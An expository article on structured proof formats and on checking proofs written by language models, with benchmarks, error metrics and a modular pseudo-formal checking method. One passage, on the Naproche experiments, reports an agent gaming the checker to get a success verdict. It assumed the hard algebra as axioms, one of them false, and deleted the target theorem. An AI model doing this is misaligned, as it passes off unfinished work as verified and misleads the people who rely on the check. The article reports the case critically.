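# Structured proof formats for checking mathematics written by language models

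## What it means to check a proof, and how well models do it

A mathematical proof is a written argument that a conclusion follows from stated premises. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more, now write proofs of statements from current research, and someone has to check whether these proofs are right. A structured proof format makes checking easier by marking off the parts of the argument as numbered steps, as separate lemmas with their own premises, or, in the strictest formats, as code that a computer program can check.

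Checking proofs is slow even for experts. In June 2026 about thirty mathematicians refereed 39 solutions by AI systems for First Proof, a project that tests such systems on unpublished research problems. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, said one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions" (quoted by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences). Journals also struggle to check proofs by human authors. The essay *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long.

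### The parts of a proof and how they fail

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the premises that a and b are even. The first step is to write a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, which is the definition of "even". The second step is to add them to get a + b = 2(m + n), which is even because it is twice a whole number. Checking the proof means asking whether each step follows from the premises, the earlier steps or a result that mathematicians already accept, and whether the last line is the statement to be proved. Long proofs work the same way, except that steps are grouped into lemmas (smaller results with proofs of their own), which can be used later without repeating their proofs.

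*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) lists five kinds of serious fault for its checking model to report: a false central claim, an invalid inference, a theorem whose conditions do not hold, a missing case, and an important step without justification. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a proof with a false claim that is easy to catch. Multiplying out both sides of an algebraic identity reveals the wrong coefficient on one term. A proof also fails if it uses a theorem whose conditions do not hold, for example by applying the intermediate value theorem, which requires a continuous function, to a function with a jump. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 that splits an olympiad problem into cases but never treats one of them. The open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as checker, accepted the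 step.

An error is harder to see when the author proves a claim in one form and later uses a stronger one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. An early result shows that a certain set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as a proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} contains numbers of different signs but not the negative of either.

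Gaps are harder to judge, because every readable proof leaves something out. *One-Sided Verification* tells its checker to ignore omitted algebra that a competent grader could fill in without a new idea, and to report a gap that needs a new lemma or a missing case. Pandit and colleagues' annotators were stricter, and gave no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solution had properly justified Y. Two careful checkers can therefore disagree about a step that neither has misread, and some of the "errors" in any measurement of checkers come from such disagreements.

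*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that does not contain the result. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports circular arguments, patterns that the model tried on small cases but never proved, and appeals to theorems that do not exist.

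### The whole-proof judge

The usual automatic checker is a whole-proof judge, a language model that reads an entire proof and reports whether or where it is wrong. It needs no special format and only one call per proof, so nearly everyone starts with it.

Length is one reason models make mistakes when checking proofs. To test a step on page nine, a model has to find the definition on page one, the assumptions in force at that step and the exact wording of the lemma in use, with the rest of the proof also in its input. Language models tend to do worse at a task as the input grows, an effect researchers call context rot. Barkallah and colleagues base their method on this observation: they divide a proof into parts and check each separately.

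The other reason is that plausible text around a bad step makes the step more convincing. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls this context poisoning. In a test on ten flawed research-level proofs, a whole-proof judge rejected eight. The two it accepted presented false statements, on matters unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. Two proofs are weak evidence, but work on larger sets suggests the same. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, examined flawed olympiad proofs that their judges had accepted. In all the models, they found that the judge sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it, and sometimes supplied the missing argument itself and passed the proof without mentioning the repair. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language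 Math Proofs* (2025) found that an automatic grader gave high marks for looking complete, and treated a broken reduction, which invalidates the whole method, as a missing detail.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules of Lean's logic and accepts or rejects it. *What is the kernel?* describes it as the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in that logic and checking them for correctness. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that anyone who relies on the result has to trust the implementation of the kernel that checked it. Lean also tracks the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which each proof depends, so that readers can audit them, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*. The kernel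 cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Barkallah and colleagues give two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. First, a strict grammar and type system give every statement exactly one meaning, so nobody has to guess whether "small" means "less than 1" or "tending to zero". Second, the proof is divided into independent units, each with explicit premises and an explicit conclusion. A checker can take the earlier units as given, check only whether the current unit's conclusion follows from its premises, and identify which unit contains an error. Ordinary proofs often lack both properties. Translating them into Lean requires formal definitions of everything they mention, and the existing libraries do not cover all of modern research mathematics.

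### Measuring a checker

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a flawed proof or step, which is a false acceptance, or flag a sound one, which is a false rejection. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags.

Suppose a judge reads 100 proofs, 60 of them flawed. It flags 50, of which 45 are flawed. Its precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its recall is 45/60, or 75%. It has made 15 false acceptances and 5 false rejections. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed proofs that the judge rejects (here 75%) and the share of sound proofs that it accepts (35 of 40, or 87.5%). Here that is about 81%. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however few flawed proofs the set contains. The balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the same two shares, is zero for such a judge.

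The older term "false negative" is easy to misread because papers use it in opposite senses. Naik and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that the judge accepts, while Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, use it for a sound proof that the judge rejects.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects whether a model errs by accepting flawed proofs or by rejecting sound ones. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 204 contest proofs, most of them flawed. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, while the model still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. But when Naik and colleagues gave the same strict prompt to GPT-5.2, balanced accuracy fell by 27 points because the prompt pushed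 models towards rejecting correct proofs.

### Running the check several times

Pessimistic aggregation is a simple way to raise recall by running the check several times and rejecting the proof if any run finds an error. If a single run catches a certain error with probability p, then at least one of n independent runs catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of a false alarm grows by the same formula. The table assumes a check that catches an error 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on a sound proof 5% of the time.

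| Independent runs | Flawed proof rejected | Sound proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% |
| 8 | 98% | 34% |

Whether eight runs are worth it depends on how many of the proofs are flawed. If half are flawed, precision falls from 89% with one run to 74% with eight. If one in ten is flawed, precision falls from 47% to 25%, so with eight runs three of every four rejections are mistaken.

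Majority voting does not help here. If nine runs each catch an error 40% of the time, a majority will catch it only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Huang and colleagues found that voting changed almost nothing on olympiad proofs, while pessimistic aggregation kept improving as they added runs. They reason that models rarely find errors but usually have a sound argument when they report one, so a single objection should outweigh several approvals.

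The arithmetic assumes independent runs, but real runs use the same model on the same text. When Barkallah and colleagues ran a whole-proof judge repeatedly on research-level proofs, its recall hardly rose. Adding a second model may not help either. On a set of 200 proofs from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four leading models all mislabelled the same 26, though some of those cases depend on labelling conventions.

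### The test sets

Most of the measurements in this field use a few collections of proofs.

| Test set | Size | Who wrote the proofs | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 proofs for 80 olympiad-level problems; 1,860 steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct or incorrect, for every step |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems | Internal Google models | Human mark from 0 to 7 |
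| First Proof, first batch | 10 research questions | Anyone who took part | No formal grades |
| First Proof, second batch | 39 solutions to 10 research problems | Four AI systems | Two or three expert reports and a four-level grade |

Labeling Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it derived from an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was fine, so one early mistake can lead to a long run of steps marked incorrect.

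*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which marks proofs on the IMO scale, where 7 means complete and 6 means almost correct. Researchers who want a yes-or-no label generally count 7 as correct and everything else as flawed, so a proof with one small slip gets the same label as a worthless one. The marks also contain errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 rejected a proof with full marks under pessimistic aggregation, where one objection is enough to reject. Nine of the rejections pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, nine to something minor, and two made no sense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. Pessimistic aggregation therefore suits strong models far better than weak ones, and strong models probably check proofs better than their scores on this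 test set suggest.

First Proof uses problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) posted ten questions in February 2026 for the community to try, and withheld the proofs, each roughly five pages or less, for about a week. For the second batch, the organizers ran four systems themselves, gave them no human help, and graded every solution on the advice of referees. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Barkallah and colleagues later turned part of this batch into a test for checkers, with 16 proofs on which the referees agreed and 24 errors they had described. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best of five systems passed nine of the ten problems in a third batch, from October 2026. It advises against pooling this batch with the second,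 because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Current scores

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mainly study a small verifier trained on labels from Lean, but in October 2026 they also prompted four commercial models to judge whole proofs. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
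| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |

Even the best of these judges gets about one proof in seven wrong, averaged over sound and flawed proofs. The table is not a reliable record of progress, though. A year earlier, Pandit and colleagues measured 89.7 for the older GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, higher than any of these four judges. The two teams used different prompts and token limits, which may well explain more of the difference than the models do.

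Results under contest conditions are similar. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that its system entered the 2026 IMO and that its automatic verifiers scored its solutions at roughly 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave them 30, just enough for a gold medal. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Both proofs had passed the system's final selection panel, but each earned only one point out of seven.

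Research mathematics is harder to judge. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the 16 First Proof solutions with high reasoning effort, web search and explicit instructions to check every citation and look for counterexamples. In one run, judging each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors the referees had reported, and about a quarter of the errors it flagged matched nothing in the referees' reports.

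## Structured proofs before language models

People were laying out proofs to expose errors decades before language models began to write them. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist trained as a mathematician, made the most detailed early proposal in *How to Write a Proof* (1993). He complained that mathematicians had improved their notation since the seventeenth century but still wrote proofs as essays. He cited anecdotal evidence that up to a third of papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. His method refines natural deduction, in which each line of a formal proof follows by a fixed rule from earlier lines or from a temporary assumption.

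### Lamport's format

A proof in this format is a list of numbered steps, each with its own proof underneath. That proof is either a short justification naming the facts it uses ("by 2 and 3") or another numbered list one level down. For example, the proof of step 2 may be steps 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and step 2.2 may have a list of its own. The last step of every list is "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever that list has to prove.

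Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, describes several kinds of step besides the plain assertion.

| Step | Effect | What its proof must show |
|---|---|---|
| ASSUME A, PROVE B | States that B follows from A | B, with A available only inside this proof |
| SUFFICES B | Makes B the new goal | B implies the old goal |
| PICK x with property P | Introduces the name x | Something with property P exists |
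| CASE A | Treats one case of the argument | The current goal, given A |

After a series of CASE steps, the proof of the Q.E.D. step has to show that the cases cover every possibility, so a missing case should become apparent there.

The numbering also limits which steps a proof can use. The proof of step 3.3.4 can cite steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3. It cannot cite step 2.4.1, because the proof of that step may rely on an assumption that no longer applies. In ordinary prose, it is often hard to tell where an assumption stops applying.

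### One proof written twice

Lamport's main example comes from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The claim is that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative f′ is positive there. In prose, the proof runs roughly like this:

> Take points a < b in the interval. Then some x between them satisfies f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). Since f′(x) is positive, so is the fraction. But b − a is positive, so f(b) > f(a).

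Here is the same proof in Lamport's format, lightly reworded, with step 2 expanded by one more level. I is the interval, and [a, b] is the part of the number line from a to b, including the endpoints.

```
1. SUFFICES  ASSUME  (i) a and b lie in I   (ii) a < b
             PROVE   f(b) > f(a)
   Proof: definition of "increasing".
2. Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
   2.1. f has a derivative at every point of [a, b].
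        Proof: 1(i), and f has a derivative on I.
   2.2. f is continuous on [a, b].
        Proof: 2.1; differentiable functions are continuous.
   2.3. Q.E.D.
        Proof: 1(ii), 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′ is positive everywhere between a and b.
   Proof: 1(i) and the hypothesis on f′.
4. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0.
   Proof: 2 and 3.
5. Q.E.D.
   Proof: b − a > 0 by 1(ii), so 4 gives f(b) > f(a).
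          By 1, this is enough.
```

Spivak's prose proof starts by taking two points in an interval, but his definition of an interval allows a single point or none. In a structured proof, an author who chooses something has to prove that it exists, which is impossible here. In his first attempt, Lamport could only write "???" as the justification. But "increasing" means that f(b) > f(a) whenever a < b, so the proof can assume that a and b are given instead of choosing them. Spivak leaves this out, so he never explains why the last line of his proof establishes the corollary.

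The prose version leaves out more at step 2. It does not mention the Mean Value Theorem, which guarantees that x exists, or the theorem's condition that f be continuous on [a, b]. Continuity follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier in the book. In the structured version each condition has its own step, so a writer who tried to apply the theorem to a function with a jump could not justify step 2.2.

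Steps 2.1 and 3 still rely on an unstated assumption, that I contains every point between a and b. Lamport says that whether to spell this out depends on the reader. He made it a separate step when he wrote the proof in TLA+, his formal language for describing algorithms, and had a program check it. In that version he assumes the Mean Value Theorem, the continuity theorem and five simple facts about real numbers without proof.

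### Errors found and objections raised

Lamport's favorite evidence for structured proofs is an error in a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem from John Kelley's *General Topology*. The theorem states that if each of two sets can be paired off with part of the other, the two sets can be paired off with each other. In the early 1970s, Lamport was expanding the proof for a class and realized after five pages that it was wrong. About twenty years later, he reread it several times and could see nothing wrong, but when he started rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error within minutes.

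Lamport had a similar experience with his own work. His co-author Martín Abadi had written conventional proofs that convinced them both. When they rewrote these proofs in the structured style, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. In their next project, several conjectures with plausible proof sketches turned out to be false. His rule of thumb was to expand a proof until its lowest-level statements are obvious, and then expand it one more level.

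All this evidence is one author's testimony, with no comparison group. Writing a structured proof also does not guarantee that the writer will find an error. A mathematician told Lamport that he had written out Kelley's argument as a structured proof and still missed the mistake. He found it only while typing the proof up for Lamport to read.

The obvious objection to structured proofs is their length. Even before Lamport expanded step 2, the structured version of Spivak's proof took up about 40% more vertical space than the original. A referee of one of Lamport's longer papers found the style "very tedious" and complained that it did not separate routine manipulations from the surprising parts. Others told Lamport that such proofs do not explain why a theorem is true.

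Lamport replies that readers can stop at any level. The top-level steps give the outline, and readers open the proof of a step only if they doubt that step. This is easiest on a screen that can hide the unopened proofs. The writer can add an informal sketch at any level to convey the idea. A second referee, whom the editor had asked to check the proofs, thought the format might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable.

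One of the two referees wanted to learn the techniques, and the other wanted to find out whether the proofs were right. Lamport had noticed the same division among his readers in 1993 and conceded that the format did not seem ideal for people who want only the main ideas. By 2011 he was calling the objections "essentially emotional", which is unfair to the first referee. Tedium matters less when a program reads the proof, but someone still has to supply the extra detail.

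### Calculational proofs

Many computer scientists prefer a format closer to school algebra. A calculational proof is a chain of expressions, each equal to the one before, with the reason for each step in braces. It is easy to read, but it offers no way to break a large proof into smaller ones, so authors usually join several chains with informal text. Ralph Back, Jim Grundy and Joakim von Wright added nested subproofs. Grundy, in *A Structured Proof Format*, uses a Finnish school-examination problem, to show that k³ + k is even for every whole number k. Slightly condensed, the proof looks like this:

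```
  even(k³ + k)
=   { take out the common factor }
  even(k · (k² + 1))
=   { a product is even when either factor is }
  even(k) or even(k² + 1)
=   { simplify the right-hand part }
      even(k² + 1)
    =   { i + 1 is even exactly when i is not }
      not even(k²)
    =   { k² = k · k, which is even exactly when k is }
      not even(k)
  even(k) or not even(k)
=   { one of the two must hold }
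  true
```

Grundy's flat version is a chain of seven equalities, four of which change only the right-hand part. Moving those four into a subproof leaves a main argument of four steps. A subproof may also use assumptions from its surroundings. To simplify "if x = 2, then x is even", the proof writer works on "x is even" separately and may assume that x = 2 while doing so.

### Between prose and code

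The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for representing proofs in a computer, in the late 1960s. Eindhoven University of Technology's *About Automath* records that the project worked through an entire textbook, Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. In the 1970s de Bruijn turned to a language between ordinary mathematical writing and complete formalization, which he called the Mathematical Vernacular. He described it in a 37-page report, *The mathematical vernacular, a language for mathematics with typed sets* (1987). The name alludes to the everyday speech of Catholic laymen, as opposed to Church Latin. In a message that Trybulec (2002) posted under the title *mathematical vernacular*, de Bruijn regretted having suggested that "the" mathematical vernacular was just his own system.

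Other people built such languages too, and the results look alike. In *The Mathematical Vernacular*, Wiedijk writes one short proof in Hyperproof, Mizar and Isar. Each version introduces a variable, assumes the premises and states the conclusions. The person writing the proof names the facts behind each conclusion, and an automatic prover fills in the logic. Only the vocabulary differs, sometimes confusingly, since "thus" in Isar corresponds to "hence" in Mizar. Wiedijk infers that people discover this style independently. That is doubtful for Isar, because *The Isabelle/Naproche Natural Language Proof Assistant* (De Lon, Koepke and colleagues, 2021) describes Mizar as a role model for Isar.

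Naproche, the subject of their paper, comes closer to ordinary prose than any of these. It checks proofs written in a controlled natural language, a restricted English that a program can parse. An author writes sentences such as "Let n be a natural number", and Naproche translates them into logical formulas. It first checks that every expression makes sense. For a² + b² = c², it checks that a, b and c can be squared and that the squares can be added. Then it checks that each claim follows from what comes before. Naproche proves easy claims itself and passes harder ones to an automatic theorem prover, with a default limit of three seconds. An author may therefore leave out any step that the prover can fill in within the time limit.

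Anyone writing a proof in Naproche has to state things that textbooks leave implicit. In *Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from Bonn, Wirtz (2026) formalizes a proof that n + 0 = n and has to declare the set of natural numbers, zero, the successor function and addition before stating any axioms about them. Naproche does not verify those axioms. The example in De Lon and colleagues' paper contains a disabled lemma called "Contradiction", left over from a test of whether the axioms were consistent.

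### Models that split TLA+ proofs

Proofs in TLA+ follow Lamport's format, and a program called TLAPS passes the lowest-level steps to automatic provers. The hard part is finding the intermediate steps. Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, give that part to a language model. Their system works as follows:

1. It tries to prove the claim without the model, by collecting the relevant definitions and assumptions and calling the provers.
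2. If that fails, the model proposes smaller claims, each with its assumptions and a goal.
3. TLAPS checks that the smaller claims together imply the original one. If they do not, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
4. The system applies the same procedure to each smaller claim.

In one contest problem, x and y are whole numbers with 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80, and the task is to prove that x = 26. The system split the proof into two claims, that (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81 and that this equation forces x = 26. The provers established both without further help.

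Checking the split first saves work, because the system never tries to prove sub-claims that together would not imply the theorem. A false sub-claim can still pass step 3, since a falsehood implies anything, but the system will then fail to prove it in step 4.

According to Zhou and Tripakis's slides, the model writes only the formulas, and the program builds the TLA+ proof around them. This matters because models were trained on little TLA+. When they wrote entire proofs, at most 20% of the attempts were valid TLA+, while 64% to 87% of their proposed splits were valid. None of the six models tested is newer than 2025, so the gap may well be smaller today.

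The test set contained 119 theorems, 26 about distributed protocols and 93 from mathematics collections. The table gives the percentage proved, with the range across the six models.

| Method | Protocols | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Provers alone | 0 | 44.1 |
| Provers with definitions and assumptions supplied (step 1) | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Model writes the whole proof | 0–15.4 | 0–29.0 |
| Model splits the claim recursively | 38.5–50.0 | 53.8–59.1 |

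Splitting works far better than asking the model for a complete proof, but most of the success comes from step 1, which uses no model. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, splitting added three protocol proofs and nine mathematical ones. Zhou and Tripakis also compared splitting with a stronger baseline, which counts a theorem as proved if either step 1 or the model's whole proof succeeds. Splitting did better than this baseline with four models, equally well with GPT-5 and slightly worse with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

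Some failures were false rejections. In one case, the model replaced a theorem of the form "if A, then B" with the logically equivalent "if not B, then not A", and TLAPS could not confirm within its time limit that proving the second statement would prove the first. A split therefore has to be correct and also easy for the particular prover to check.

### Language-model agents and Naproche

Wirtz gave Naproche to an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, which could edit files and run the checker any number of times. He presents two experiments as representative of a wider set of case studies.

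In the first, he asked for a self-contained formalization of Euclid's lemma, which states that a prime dividing a product ab must divide a or b. The agent was to follow the induction proof on Wikipedia. After nine minutes and twelve runs of the checker, Naproche reported success. But the agent had written the difficult algebra into the file as three axioms, which need no proof. One of them is false in ordinary arithmetic because it implies 0 < 0 for some numbers, though the proof does not use this. When Naproche later failed to apply the induction hypothesis, the agent had added two more axioms that asserted the missing conclusions. It had also deleted the passages that caused syntax errors, including the final theorem, Euclid's lemma for primes, which left only a more general version about numbers without common factors.

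For the second experiment, Wirtz removed the proof from an expert's formalization of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, whose textbook proof had fooled Lamport. The agent had to supply the missing proof, with the definitions, background results and theorem statement already in place. It succeeded on the tenth run, after twelve minutes. All nine failures were parsing errors, and Wirtz judged the mathematical argument flawless from the first draft.

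The two tasks differ in more than the amount of expert preparation, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. But they do show that a person needs to read the axioms and theorem statements. A reviewer who had read only those in the first file would have found both the assumed algebra and the missing lemma. This fits Wirtz's argument that Naproche can check individual steps while a reviewer concentrates on the underlying theory.

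## Rewriting a proof into modules and checking each one

Naproche and TLAPS accept only proofs written in their own languages. Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford also divide the proof into small parts, but they use a language model as the checker, so the proof can stay in ordinary mathematical English. A single model, without extra training, takes a finished proof in any style, rewrites it as a pseudo-formal proof, checks each part separately, and sorts the resulting objections. It then repeats the whole process several times.

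A pseudo-formal proof consists of modules, each containing premises, a conclusion and an argument that connects them. A module can inherit premises from the module that contains it, and its argument can use the conclusions of other modules as long as these references are not circular.

Suppose a solver has to prove that 24 divides n³ − 4n for every even number n, and relies on a false rule. A model might rewrite the proof like this:

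```
THEOREM.        Premise: n is even.
                Conclusion: 24 divides n³ − 4n.
  Proof:        Propositions 1 and 2, since a number divisible
                by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24.
```

PROPOSITION 1.  Premise: as in the theorem.
                Conclusion: 4 divides n³ − 4n.
  Proof:        Write n = 2m. Then n³ − 4n = 8m³ − 8m.

PROPOSITION 2.  Premise: as in the theorem.
                Conclusion: 6 divides n³ − 4n.
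  Proof:        Write n = 2m. Then n³ − 4n = 8(m − 1)m(m + 1), and
                6 divides any product of three consecutive numbers.
```

Both propositions are correct. The theorem's proof is wrong, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The theorem itself is true, since 8(m − 1)m(m + 1) is divisible by 8 and by 3.

### Translation without repairs

Anyone copying out this proof who knows some number theory will be tempted to write "divisible by 8 and by 3" in the theorem's proof, which would hide the error from the module checks. Barkallah and colleagues therefore tell the translating model to keep the original wording and order where it can, and to make only the edits the format requires. The model must not repair or strengthen the argument, add missing justifications, or leave out relevant detail.

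Other rules concern the proof's structure. For olympiad proofs, the model may use two levels below the theorem, called propositions and lemmas. The theorem's proof may cite only propositions, and a proposition's proof may cite only its own lemmas and earlier propositions. The model may not split a proposition into a single lemma that repeats it, because that would add a level without making anything easier to check.

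A separate model call then compares each module with the original proof, looking for claims that have become stronger or weaker, arguments that have been added or dropped, and changes in notation, logic or assumptions. This faithfulness check does not assess whether the mathematics is right. If it finds discrepancies, the translating model receives a list of them and tries again, up to three attempts in all for olympiad proofs and five for research papers. If the last attempt still contains discrepancies, the procedure uses it anyway.

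The rules for rewriting the research-level proofs from First Proof are stricter. The model may use up to five levels, and after each argument it lists the modules the argument cites. If the original asserts a step without proving it, the rewrite must give "None" as that step's proof. The model must also keep any admission by the solver that the argument is partial or conditional. It may not merge steps that the original derives one after another, because merging can hide an error.

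These proofs also go through a second faithfulness check, which compares the whole rewrite with the whole original. It looks for missing definitions, altered quantifiers (such as "almost every" becoming "every"), and changed names. Changed names matter because if a solver invents a mathematical object and the rewrite gives it the name of a real one, readers can no longer see that it was invented.

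### One call per module

For each module, the checker receives the conclusion, the argument, the inherited premises, and the statements of any other modules the argument uses. It does not see the proofs of those modules and may assume they are correct. It only has to decide whether the argument establishes the conclusion. When the argument uses an earlier result, the checker has to confirm that that result's conditions hold here and that the definitions match.

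Each call can safely assume the other results because no modules depend on each other in a circle. If the arguments in the modules that use no others are valid, their conclusions hold. The conclusions of the modules that use them then hold too, if their own arguments are valid, and so on up to the theorem. If one lemma is false, only its own module should fail.

In the example, the checks of the two propositions should pass and the check of the theorem should fail. In the same way, the checker flagged the lemma in the 2024 olympiad solution that overstated an earlier result about the set S. It had the exact wording of the earlier result next to the lemma.

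The input to each module check also stays short. On Hard2Verify, its average length did not grow with the length of the original proof.

When the olympiad checker rejects a module, it also classifies the fault as a gap that needs a substantial new argument, an omission that any expert would accept, or a wrong justification that takes little work to fix. The rule about 4 and 6 belongs in the last class because the formula in Proposition 1 already shows divisibility by 8.

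### Why the objections need a second look

Dividing a proof into modules creates more chances for a false alarm. If a sound proof has ten modules and the checker wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, independently of the others, all ten pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten is a realistic number, since the rewritten proofs on Hard2Verify averaged 9.9 modules.

| Modules | Sound proof passes, 5% false alarms per module | Sound proof passes, 1% false alarms per module |
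|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |

Repeating the check makes this worse. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound modules, a sound ten-module proof would pass eight independent runs under pessimistic aggregation less than 2% of the time. For 95% of sound ten-module proofs to pass a single run, the false rejection rate per module would have to be about 0.5%.

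Barkallah and colleagues therefore add a calibrator, another call to the model, which takes the original proof, the rewrite and all the objections as input. It determines whether each objection applies to the original or only to the rewrite, and drops trivial objections. It also converts the location of each objection to the original's numbering, since "Proposition 7" in the rewrite may be "Lemma 4.3" in the paper. In the example above, a calibrator that removed four out of five false alarms would lower their rate per module from 5% to 1%, and 90% of sound proofs would pass.

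The user describes in ordinary language how strict the checker should be, and the right level depends on how serious a mistake would be. According to *From Solvers to Research*, an incorrect solution in First Proof's third batch could score below zero, while a blank scored zero. A team filtering its own proofs for that contest would want a strict checker.

The calibrator can report errors that the module checks missed, both on olympiad proofs and on published papers. On olympiad proofs, it also runs when the module checks found nothing, and it gives its own verdict on every original step. It is in effect a whole-proof judge with hints. Its input is longer than the ordinary judge's, so any harm that long inputs do to a model's judgment can return at this stage.

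For the First Proof solutions, the team gave the calibrator a narrower role. It could reject an objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplied the material reported as missing or misstated. It could not overrule the checker on the mathematics or report new errors. This left the decision with the module checker, which had web search for these proofs and had examined each cited result in detail.

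The last stage repeats the first three and combines the results pessimistically, so an error counts if any run reports it. Each repetition normally starts with a new rewrite, so if one rewrite hides an error, another may preserve it.

### Results on olympiad proofs

On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini at medium reasoning effort for every stage and for the whole-proof judge, which received the benchmark's own prompt. They ran both methods eight times on each of the 200 proofs. They gave the benchmark's division of the solutions into steps to the calibrator, because it had to label each step correct or incorrect, but not to the translating model.

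After eight runs, both methods had found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular procedure mistakenly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. It also had higher precision at any given recall for individual steps.

The advantage is less clear for judging whether a whole proof is right. When the team counted a proof as rejected if any run flagged any step, the modular procedure had much higher recall than the judge, but its precision was not consistently better. Precision on whole proofs can fail to improve even when a checker wrongly flags fewer steps. Suppose one checker flags ten sound steps, all in the same two sound proofs, and another flags seven, each in a different sound proof. The second checker rejects seven sound proofs instead of two. The modular procedure is more useful to someone who wants a list of places to inspect than to someone who wants only a verdict.

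### Papers with errors that their authors corrected

Olympiad solutions are short compared with research papers. To test longer proofs, the team built ArxivMathGradingBench from papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post preprints. Authors who replace a paper there can leave a comment about what changed. The construction worked as follows:

1. A program searched the comments on mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 for words such as "error", "fix" or "flaw" together with "lemma", "theorem" or "proposition".
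2. GPT-5.4 nano removed comments that described only typos, formatting or better exposition, and kept both major and minor mathematical corrections.
3. The researchers checked the remaining entries by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known error locations.
4. The checker receives the version from before the correction.

The errors vary greatly in importance. Giovanni Forni corrected a lemma after a colleague pointed out a mistake in the calculations, and the main results did not change. Guillaume Rond reported that a proof had overlooked one of the equations defining a set. This affected the main result, and Rond did not know whether that result was true.

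A checker returns a list of locations, and GPT-5.4 mini matches them against the known ones. An objection counts if it names the right theorem or points to something inside that theorem's statement or proof. A checker can therefore get credit for a mistaken objection in the right place. When the team required the same label on 35 of the papers, the modular procedure's lead over the judge grew.

The labels are also incomplete, because authors disclose only the errors they know about and choose to mention. If a checker finds another real error in the same paper, that finding counts as a false positive. The reported precision is therefore a lower bound, and nobody knows how far below the true value it is.

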